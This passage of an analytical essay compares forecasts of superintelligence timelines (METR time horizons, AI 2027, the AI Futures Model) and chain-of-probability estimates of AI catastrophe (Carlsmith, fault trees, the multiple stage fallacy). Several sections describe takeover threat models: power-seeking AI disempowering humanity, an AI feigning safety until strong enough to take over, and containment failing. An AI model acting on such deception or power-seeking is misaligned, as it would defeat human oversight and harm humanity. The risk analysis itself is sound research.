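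Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in a 2021 essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". He argued that brains and AI programs use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs, and that nobody has yet found the algorithms that will matter. He also pointed out that the roboticist Hans Moravec had used this kind of comparison in the 1980s to predict that AI would arrive around 2010. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied that the framework was better for bounding the date than for pinpointing it, since an unforeseen method would make AI arrive sooner. Alexander didn't take a side in his review, which he subtitled "A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work".

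Alexander returned to the question in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He finds that most of the assumptions Cotra's critics challenged have held up, including her bet that larger versions of existing systems would keep improving. But he writes that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible", and that most current forecasts run from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Alexander is not neutral, since he co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario with much earlier dates, but Cotra has also moved her own estimate earlier.

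Yudkowsky was probably right that 2050 was too late. He offered few numbers of his own, though he gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, not entirely seriously. The method's flexibility is another problem. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the first author of *AI 2027*, put his own values into Cotra's spreadsheet and recalls getting a median of around 2030. If the same model can produce 2030 or 2050, depending on inputs that reasonable people dispute, most of the information in the answer comes from whoever chooses the inputs.

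### METR's time horizons

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures what AI systems can do instead of what it costs to train them. Its staff hire professionals to do software tasks against the clock, and they record how long the successful attempts take. AI systems then attempt the same tasks several times each. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. (Cotra's "horizon" was different: how long a system in training waits for feedback.)

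The calculation fits a curve to each system's results. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where α reflects the system's ability and β how steeply its success falls off as tasks get longer. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% reliability and 25 minutes at 80%, according to figures that tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, copied from METR's report. Those two points fix β at about 0.56, and the curve then gives GPT-5 about a 26% chance on an eight-hour task. But this does not mean a 26% chance on every such task. On tasks that take people roughly two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

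The horizon has grown exponentially, and the growth has sped up. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found a doubling about every seven months since 2019. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Early in 2026, the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* reported growth of about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. The post predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and error took up a large share of developers' computing budgets. The slowdown had not happened by November 20, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, again gave a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The best public models had reached a horizon of 27 hours on a new set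 of harder tasks.

To get a date for superintelligence from METR's figures, a forecaster has to choose a time horizon that would be enough. The table starts from a time horizon of 27 hours in November 2026 and counts a year as 2,000 working hours.

| Horizon taken as enough | Doublings needed | Date if doubling takes 3.6 months | Date if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | September 2027 | June 2028 |
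| One working year | 6.2 | October 2028 | July 2030 |
| Ten working years | 9.5 | October 2029 | June 2032 |

Errors in the measured horizon affect the forecast much less than a wrong target does. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis treating the human task times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is only 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months.

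A doubling of the time horizon may not always mean the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They used the data to estimate how difficulty changes with the time a task takes people, rather than assuming that it rises in a straight line with the logarithm of that time. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. The overall trend still holds, because estimating each system's ability directly, without converting it into human time, gives almost the same chart as METR's. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why still longer tasks should follow the old line. Their difficulty might level off, which would make the horizon shoot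 up, or it might rise more steeply.

Critics also doubt that the tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with what OpenAI and Google report about their internal research. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. METR has long warned that its tasks are cleaner than ordinary jobs and that horizons vary between fields by orders of magnitude. If the gap were a constant factor of 33, real work would lag behind the benchmark by five doublings, about 18 months at the current pace. Naam's more serious finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. That would mean horizons for real work are growing at a slower rate, so adding a fixed delay would not correct the forecast.

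### When each doubling is faster than the last

Some forecasters assume that the doublings themselves speed up. Suppose the next doubling takes d months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is

d(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n − 1)) = 10d(1 − 0.9^n)

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero, so infinitely many doublings fit into 10d months. With d = 3.6, the horizon becomes infinite 36 months from now, in November 2029.

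Under this assumption, the current level of ability hardly affects the date. The table shows how long it would take to reach a horizon of one working year from three very different starting points, if the next doubling takes 3.6 months in each case.

| Horizon today | Every doubling takes 3.6 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 27 hours | 22 months | 17 months |
| 27 minutes | 44 months | 26 months |
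| 27 seconds | 65 months | 31 months |

Cutting the starting horizon by a factor of 3,600 delays arrival by 43 months on the ordinary exponential, but by only about 13 on the accelerating curve. On that curve, arrival would come within 36 months even if the starting horizon were a nanosecond. The date depends mainly on how much shorter each doubling is than the last. If each takes 5% less time, the horizon becomes infinite after 72 months, and if each takes 20% less, after 18.

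The best argument for such a curve is that an AI system that can do everything people can do, however long it takes them, has no finite time horizon. If such a system ever exists, the curve must at some point rise faster than any exponential. *AI 2027* also argues that the skills needed for one-year and two-year projects differ less than those needed for one-hour and two-hour tasks. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that the acceleration has begun or that its rate is 10%.

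The record now fits the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last better than it once did. Under that assumption, the doubling time falls by about a tenth of the time that passes, or 37 days a year. Starting from Greenblatt's 185 days for 2024, it predicts about 148 days for 2025 and 112 for 2026. The measured values were about 135 and 110. However, a single jump to a faster steady pace, caused by the new spending on trial-and-error training, would look much the same over so short a period. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data on models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve did. A hyperbolic curve, like the one this assumption produces, reaches infinity on a fixed date.

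### *AI 2027* and its timelines model

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) made the accelerating curve widely known. It is a month-by-month story in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Lifland, one of the authors, acknowledged in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that any specific prediction about an AI's goals will probably be wrong. The numerical forecasts were in appendices. The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for such AI to arrive. Their medians, the dates by which they thought its arrival more likely than not, were later, as can happen when a distribution has an early peak and a long tail. Many readers mistook 2027 for the median.

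The timelines model estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. Each run of the simulation drew a doubling time, the horizon a superhuman coder would need, and either an exponential or an accelerating trend. It then adjusted for AI speeding up research along the way. After many runs, the program calculated the share in which the coder had arrived by each date. Lifland compared one output, December 2028, with his own median of 2030.

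In June 2025 the blogger titotal, a physicist, worked through the code and published a long critique, mainly of the accelerating curve. In runs that used this curve, the date barely changed when titotal entered absurdly short starting horizons, for the reason the nanosecond example shows. The curve also fit METR's earlier measurements poorly, and titotal found errors in how the simulation handled research speedups. More broadly, titotal argued that an elaborate simulation made a few guesses look more rigorous than they were.

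Lifland replied that several of the criticisms were correct, and changed the model, which pushed its dates later. He defended some acceleration, arguing that the horizon must eventually become infinite, and said that the authors' overall forecasts did not rest on this one model. The last point is fair, since his own median was already later than the simulated one. But titotal's central result stands. If the percentage is a guess and the answer depends mainly on it, the simulated dates mainly reflect that guess, however many times the simulation is run.

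Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) later accepted part of this view. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* lists two "huge weaknesses" of relying on time horizons: it is unclear which horizon, if any, corresponds to full automation of coding, and people disagree so strongly about acceleration that they get "vastly different predictions".

### The AI Futures Model

Their replacement, the AI Futures Model, simulates a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The milestone for coding is now an Automated Coder, a system so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. By August 2026 the authors could judge how far off it was from time horizons, company revenue and coding uplift. They put the most trust in uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

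A simple version of the uplift method uses three numbers. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and took an uplift of 20 as enough. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. But the current uplift is not well known. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In a survey at Anthropic, the average answer was 4. Starting from 1.04 and keeping Kokotajlo's other numbers moves the date to the spring of 2030. Starting from 4, with a 3.5-month doubling time derived from the Anthropic surveys, moves it to May 2027.

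The authors each chose their own inputs and then adjusted the results by judgement. Their August forecasts for the Automated Coder assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

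The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* records that Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 at the start of the year to mid-2028 in April.

On November 5, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Readers cannot check most of the basis for this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

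Five days later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their dates forward sharply. They worked out that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They now forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones, and all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development substantially. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to outperform top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Several methods fed into these judgements:

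| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on a general index of AI ability | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much research work it has automated | Late 2027 |
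| Extending the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

They also used a toy model by Tom Davidson, whose 2021 prior gave AGI an 8% chance of arriving by 2036. The model puts superintelligence about a year away if software improvements alone can drive runaway progress.

The February 2027 figure deserves the most caution. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, gave a probability of under 4% to a speedup this large by November. The forecast therefore uses fewer than 4 of every 100 runs, those that matched the speedup. Discarding the others is right if the model's structure is sound and its typical inputs were wrong. But such an improbable result is also a reason to suspect the structure, and if the structure is wrong, the remaining runs may have matched the speedup by accident. Its developers say that the model was wrong and that they have not settled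 why. The forecast is also sensitive to what else the runs must match, and it moved later when they also had to show a 1.2-fold speedup in May.

### Which forecasts were too slow and which too fast

Nobody can yet grade the dates for superintelligence, but the models also made predictions about the years in between.

| Forecast | Predicted | Observed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's picture of very fast progress in 2025 | 50% horizon of perhaps 8 hours by August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | Too fast |
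| *AI 2027*'s accelerating curve | 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025 | About 5 hours for the best measured model, at only 50% reliability | Too fast |
| *AI 2027*, all measurable predictions | The pace of the scenario | 65% of that pace, revised in 2026 to about 75% | Too fast |
| METR's long-run trend, extended from January 2026 | 50% horizon somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026 | 27 hours by November, on harder tasks | Too slow |
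| AI Futures Model, August 2026 | Under a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November | About 1.7, from METR's estimate | Too slow |

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares actual progress with the scenario's pace. To their credit, Lifland and Kokotajlo had made predictions specific enough to be proved wrong. In August Lifland thought his old median of 2030 for a superhuman coder looked more accurate than the model's 2028. By November the two estimated that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario, so on this measure the forecast looked too slow, after a year and a half of looking too fast.

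Forecasters can also abandon a good forecast too soon. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Two months later a new model's horizon was measured at about 12 hours, and in Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she called her software forecasts much too conservative. November's figure of 27 hours is close to her original median, though the comparison is approximate because the tasks had changed. The measurement that prompted her to say this was also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

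### Uncertainty inside a model and about the model

A simulation shows how the answer varies with its inputs, but not how it would change under a different model unless someone has written that model into it. Suppose a horizon of ten working years would be enough, which is 9.5 doublings from 27 hours, and that the next doubling will take between 3 and 5 months.

| Shape of the trend | Time to ten working years, across that range | With a 3.6-month doubling |
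|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 19 to 32 months | 23 months |
| Every doubling takes the same time | 29 to 48 months | 34 months |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time | 44 to 74 months | 53 months |

A forecaster who simulated only the steady trend would report an interval of 29 to 48 months, which would exclude the central estimates of both alternatives no matter how many simulations were run. *AI 2027*'s model did better because its runs included both exponential and accelerating trends, and Cotra assigned a 10% probability to every anchor being too low. These steps cover only the alternatives the modellers thought of. As *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out, extrapolation assumes continuity and cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

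Even for alternatives on the list, the forecaster has to decide how to combine them. David Roodman reviewed a draft of Cotra's report in April 2020, and his main criticism, in *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, was of its "ecumenical" approach. Suppose two equally credible anchors have medians of 10^30 and 10^36 FLOP, each uncertain by a factor of 100 either way (one standard deviation). If they are rival hypotheses and only one can be right, the forecaster should average the two distributions, which gives a 95% interval from about 10^27 to 10^39. If they are independent measurements of the same quantity, Bayes' rule says to multiply the distributions, which narrows the interval to between 10^30 and 10^36. At Cotra's rates of growth, the averaged interval is 32 years wide and the multiplied one is 14. Cotra averaged, which seems the safer choice for anchors that contradict one another.

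Agreement between methods can make a forecaster overconfident for a similar reason. In August Kokotajlo noticed that time horizons, revenue and uplift all gave nearly the same date for the Automated Coder, and he became slightly more confident. Yet he had chosen the inputs for all three, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes that its authors might have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views. Less than three months later they were revising all their dates.

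His co-authors widened their forecasts instead. Lifland moved his later to allow for "unknown model limitations and mistakes", after seeing the earlier model fail this way. Halstead's simulation gave the Automated Coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought that too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, to allow for bottlenecks he could name and for "unknown unknowns", whose size he had to guess.

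## Estimating catastrophe by multiplying the steps that lead to it

A date for superintelligence leaves open what happens once it arrives. To get from arrival to catastrophe, the best-known estimates list the things that would all have to go wrong, put a probability on each, and multiply. They rely on the chain rule of probability. For two events it is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

and for n events

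P(A₁ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁ and … and Aₙ₋₁)

If there is a 50% chance of rain tomorrow, and a 40% chance that rain would stop the match, multiplying them gives a 20% chance that it rains and the match stops. This rule is exact for any list of events, so an estimate made this way goes wrong only if the numbers are wrong or the list leaves out other routes to the same outcome, and both are serious problems.

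### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, applies the chain rule to one kind of catastrophe. In this scenario, AI systems with the wrong objectives seek power over people, because power helps with almost any objective, and people are unable to take it back. Carlsmith considers systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power (such as science, strategy or persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. He calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware, and they need not be superintelligent.

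Each credence in the table assumes that all the premises above it are true.

| By 2070 | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
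| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's first number is his own forecast of AI progress, which he does not defend in the report. On premise 2, he expects planning and strategic awareness to be useful for many jobs, but accepts that collections of specialised tools might do those jobs instead. He finds premise 3 much harder to judge. Developers select systems that behave well on some measure, without directly controlling or understanding the systems' internal objectives. But selecting strongly against any power-seeking they can observe might help a lot, and a system that only pretended to be safe would have to avoid detection.

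For premise 4, he weighs the number of careless developers against the smaller accidents that would probably come first and serve as warnings. He gives premise 5 only 40% because a trillion dollars in damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is still very far from the disempowerment of everyone. He says he has not thought much about premise 6. He defines an existential catastrophe as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, even if it kills no one.

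The result is about 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that do not fit all six premises.

Carlsmith asks readers to hold these numbers "very lightly", for several reasons. His central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he has in mind. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Six premises at 46% each multiply to about 1%, and six at 86% each to about 40%, so opinions need not be extreme to cover that range. He also considers the premises too loosely worded for a prediction market, and notes that the people he discusses the subject with most are heavily selected for being worried about it.

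In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to above 10%, but gave no new figures for the premises. Small increases at each step could explain the change. Raising each of the first five credences by a seventh, to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46%, roughly doubles the product.

### Why the factors must be conditional

Suppose a reader overlooked the assumption behind the table and took the six numbers as separate probabilities. The 40% for premise 5 would then be a 40% chance that AI permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity by 2070, more than seven times what Carlsmith believes. The separate probabilities p₁ to pₙ of n events do not determine the probability that all of them happen. They only confine it to a range:

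max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all n) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

Carlsmith's six numbers add up to 3.85. Subtracting 5 gives a negative number, so the lower bound is zero. The upper bound is the smallest of the six, 40%. The probability would be zero if, for instance, the two events with a probability of 40% never happened together. It would be 40% if those two always happened together and the other four always accompanied them. Multiplying the separate numbers gives 5%, but that would be correct only if the events were independent or by luck.

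Conditional probabilities avoid this problem, but they are harder to estimate because a later step may depend on how an earlier one happened. For example, Premise 1 is satisfied whether APS systems become feasible in 2027 or in 2069. Nate Soares of MIRI, who reviewed the report in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, would give humanity much better odds if AGI came after 2070.

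Someone persuaded by recent forecasts might update the estimate by treating the first two premises as certain, which leaves 40% × 65% × 40% × 95%, or 9.9%. But Carlsmith chose those four credences when he thought the technology might take decades. If less time to prepare makes failure more likely, someone who expects the technology sooner should also raise some of them, which gives a result above 9.9%.

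### Fault trees

Five years before Carlsmith's report, *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) addressed a similar question with a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to study accidents such as those at nuclear power plants. The accident is at the top, and below it are the events that could cause it, joined by AND where all of them must happen and by OR where any one is enough.

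In their tree, catastrophe occurs when six conditions all hold. Superintelligence has to be achievable through an AI that repeatedly improves itself, people have to build such an AI, and containment has to fail. Human attempts to give the AI safe goals have to fail, the AI must not arrive at safe goals by itself, and nothing must deter it from acting on unsafe ones. The top of the tree is therefore a chain like Carlsmith's. Lower down, some conditions can be met in more than one way. For example, people might build the first self-improving AI to a new design or by copying a human brain, and their attempt to give it safe goals could fail through a mistake in the theory, a coding error or sabotage.

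The trees also differ from Carlsmith's premises in what counts as a catastrophe. Barrett and Baum assume in their model that losing control to a superintelligence is not catastrophic in itself, while Carlsmith is 95% confident that losing power permanently and unintentionally would be catastrophic.

They assigned no probabilities, because they thought that doing so rigorously would take much more research. In two places they did not know how the events combined, so they drew a gate marked "AND/OR?". One of these gates joins the failures of four kinds of safety measure that designers might build into an AI before its intelligence takes off. The gate should be an AND if any one measure would keep the AI safe, since all four would then have to fail, and an OR if the AI needs all four. Suppose each measure independently has a 50% chance of failing. The chance that the AI is unsafe is then about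 6% with an AND and 94% with an OR, so choosing the wrong gate would make the estimate badly wrong even if the four probabilities were accurate.

In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) assigned probabilities to the six conditions at the top. They set three to 100% for convenience and used the others to represent a dispute between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Bostrom thinks an AI with bad values might behave well until it is strong enough to take over. Goertzel expects it to give itself away first, because lies are hard to maintain. They also disagree about how hard it is to give an AI good values, and about whether a superintelligence would develop them by itself. At each step, the model takes a weighted average of the probabilities that follow from the two men's positions,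 then multiplies the averages.

Multiplying the averages treats the three disagreements as unrelated. Suppose, for illustration, that Bostrom's position implies a 90% chance of failure at each step and Goertzel's implies 10%. With equal weights, the average at each step is 50% and the product is 12.5%. But if one of them understands AI better, he is probably right about all three steps. The chance of catastrophe is then 73% if Bostrom is right and 0.1% if Goertzel is, which averages to 36.5%. Baum and colleagues offered their numbers mainly as a demonstration, but the question of whether disagreements about different steps are related comes up with every such chain.

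### The multiple stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts how Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass, from a "free-for-all" to an "endgame", and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave Trump about 75%.

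Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* uses the forecast to illustrate three errors. When people imagine the early stages going well, they don't change their minds as much as they would if they saw it happen. They also overlook ways around a stage, as when Trump won so many delegates that the convention fight in Silver's last stage never took place. And they avoid probabilities close to 100%, so a long enough list of stages will make almost anything look unlikely.

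A numerical example shows the effect of changing one's mind too little. Suppose a forecaster in 2015 gave a 20% chance that Trump was a strong candidate, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, and an 80% chance that he was a weak one, with a 40% chance of passing each stage. The chance of passing the first stage is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 50%, the same as Silver's. The chance of passing all six is 0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶, or 11%, seven times Silver's figure. After four successes, Bayes' rule raises the probability that Trump is strong to 86%, and his chance of passing the last two stages rises to 72%, close to the markets' estimate. Like Silver, this forecaster did not expect Trump to win at first, but allowed that whatever caused his early wins might also cause later ones.

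Yudkowsky's conclusion that nobody should reason in stages goes too far, because by the chain rule any probability for the whole implies some product of conditional probabilities. He called Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work an "egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied, in a note added to Yudkowsky's post, that all his probabilities were already conditional on the earlier steps. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, described the fallacy as "a way to screw up predictive modeling", which seems about right. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post quoted a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that its top forecasters broke questions into stages all the time. Others complained that the fallacy's name makes it too easy to dismiss an estimate for having stages, without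 finding an error in any of them.

Soares made this charge against Carlsmith. He argued that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about each step will drift towards 50% for each, and so towards an answer of 1 in 2ⁿ for n steps. That is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for the three-step version in Carlsmith's appendix, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. Soares's own credences for the three steps were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. For the six steps he gave 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, or 69% in total. His total fell as the number of steps increased, as he had predicted.

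Carlsmith's own totals give the charge less support. His three-step credences of 65%, 35% and 20% multiply to 4.6%, slightly less than his six-step figure, though this is weak evidence that he avoided the bias, because he deliberately made the versions agree. The method also does not explain most of the gap between Carlsmith and Soares, who multiplied probabilities for the same six steps and got answers that differ by a factor of 13. Premises 3 and 5 alone account for a factor of more than five, since Soares gives them 90% and 95% and Carlsmith gives each 40%. The list of steps made it easy to see that they disagree about how hard it is to build safe systems and about whether people could recover from a trillion-dollar disaster.

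Hesitation can still make the final estimate much too low when the chain is long. If someone should give each of six steps 90% but says 80% to be cautious, their estimate is 26% instead of 53%.

Soares's remedy was to write survival as a chain too. To survive until 2070, for instance, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and competent researchers who take it seriously. Credences of 50%, 75% and 60% in these conditions look as modest as Carlsmith's, and they give a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replied, in the text of Soares's comments, that humanity might survive even if not all three conditions held. A competent field might not need 20 years, for example. This is a good objection to that particular list, but Carlsmith's critics make the same objection to his. His estimate leaves out catastrophes in which one of the premises is false, and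 he accepts that it is therefore a lower bound.

### A recent dispute

The argument flared up again over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and listed five ways in which humanity might escape, each conditional on the failure of those before it:

| Way of escaping | Chance that it works | Chance of catastrophe so far |
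|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods make them safe | 70% | 8.1% |
| People see near misses and shut the AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI cannot defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

The blogger knew about the multiple stage fallacy and denied committing it, on the grounds that every number was conditional. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply by an alignment researcher at MIRI, finds all three of Yudkowsky's errors anyway. The list omits people who misuse an obedient AI, for instance, a danger to which Bentham's Bulldog separately gives 8%. (Misuse is a different event from the one that the 2.6% describes, so this matters only to someone who reads the figure as the total risk.)

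The two 70% figures look like the weakest point. If ordinary training has failed to make AI safe, that is evidence that alignment is hard, so better methods should seem less likely to work. The second 70% is presented as conditional on that failure, but it may not fully account for it. Lowering only that figure to 40% doubles the result to 5.2%.

The same reply contains a warning for pessimists. If we guess that humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in any one year, the chance of disaster over a century is 63%. If we guess 99.9%, it is less than 10%. Nobody can tell which figure is right for the year 2093, so the alarming total mostly reflects an arbitrary choice.

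### Many ways to fail

Pessimists often say that the case for doom is disjunctive, meaning that things can go wrong in many ways and any one of them is enough. TFD observes in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* that such arguments can inflate an estimate, just as a long list of requirements can shrink it. If the routes are mutually exclusive, their probabilities add up, so ten routes at 5% each make 50%. If the right figure for each was 1%, the total should have been 10%, but 5% does not look high for any single route. TFD adds that people rarely write the sum down and instead say that the case is disjunctive, leaving the listener to imagine a large total.

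Routes can also overlap, and adding their probabilities then counts some futures more than once. With ten routes at 5% each, the chance that at least one leads to disaster ranges from 5%, if all of them happen or none do, to 50%, if no two can happen together. If they are independent, it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A common cause therefore makes it more likely that every step in a chain happens, but less likely that at least one of several routes does.

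Carlsmith thinks arguments have a true structure, which a good list of premises should bring out. His example is the prediction that someone will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. Anyone estimating how likely that is should break it into parts and multiply their probabilities. He replied to Soares that the argument about AI also has at least two separate parts, because AI has to arrive and people have to die as a result.

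Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, takes up the same question in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*. A short chain like Carlsmith's gives a low number either because the method is biased or because the event really does have several requirements. Sempere gives both explanations some probability but leans towards the second. For example, a big catastrophe and human extinction seem to him to be distinct steps. He felt social pressure among his acquaintances to treat Soares's criticism as having settled the matter.

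Dividing probability in this way favours optimists less than one might expect. Someone who gives a weight of 70% to Carlsmith's estimate of 5% and 30% to Soares's estimate of 77% ends up at 27%. To end up at 10%, roughly Sempere's own figure for doom, that person would have to give Soares's estimate a weight of only 7%.

Sempere's figure is also lower because he distrusts long chains of reasoning built from imprecise concepts. He compares them to the argument that a tax on land value distorts no economic decisions, because nobody can make more land. The reasoning looks sound and has persuaded many people, but somebody still has to measure the land's value, which can introduce inefficiency. He suggests asking separately whether a model's concepts are good enough to support the chain, and how large the risk is if they are not. This is sensible, but it doesn't help estimate the risk if the concepts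 are inadequate, and a person who thinks Carlsmith's concepts are poor could reasonably put that risk above or below 5%.

### Bates and the choice of average

The estimates so far use a single number for each step. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Alex Bates examined what happens when people are uncertain about those numbers. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. Bates based the questions on Carlsmith's steps, but assumed that somebody builds AGI and dropped the 2070 deadline. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%. When asked directly for the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, the same people gave 23.2% on average.

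Bates then borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to estimate the probability that humanity is alone in the universe. A program picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. Each result was the risk in one simulated "world". About half of these worlds had a risk below 3%, and about one in twenty had a risk of 50% or more. Bates's headline estimate was the geometric mean, 1.6%.

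The results are lopsided because one low estimate can make the whole product small, and no high estimate can offset it. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% leaves that unchanged.

But the lopsidedness does not justify the headline. If a person thinks the world is one of several kinds, the probability of catastrophe is

P(catastrophe) = Σ P(world) × P(catastrophe | world)

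which is the ordinary average. Take two equally likely worlds with risks of 0.1% and 50%. Catastrophe happens in about a quarter of cases, so a ticket that pays a dollar if it happens is worth 25 cents. The geometric mean, whether of the probabilities or of the odds, is between 2% and 3.1%, and anyone who sold tickets at 3 cents would expect to lose heavily. A geometric mean also falls to zero if the risk is zero in even one world, however bad the others are. Bates had to change answers of 0% to 1%, and of 100% to 99%, before the calculation could run.

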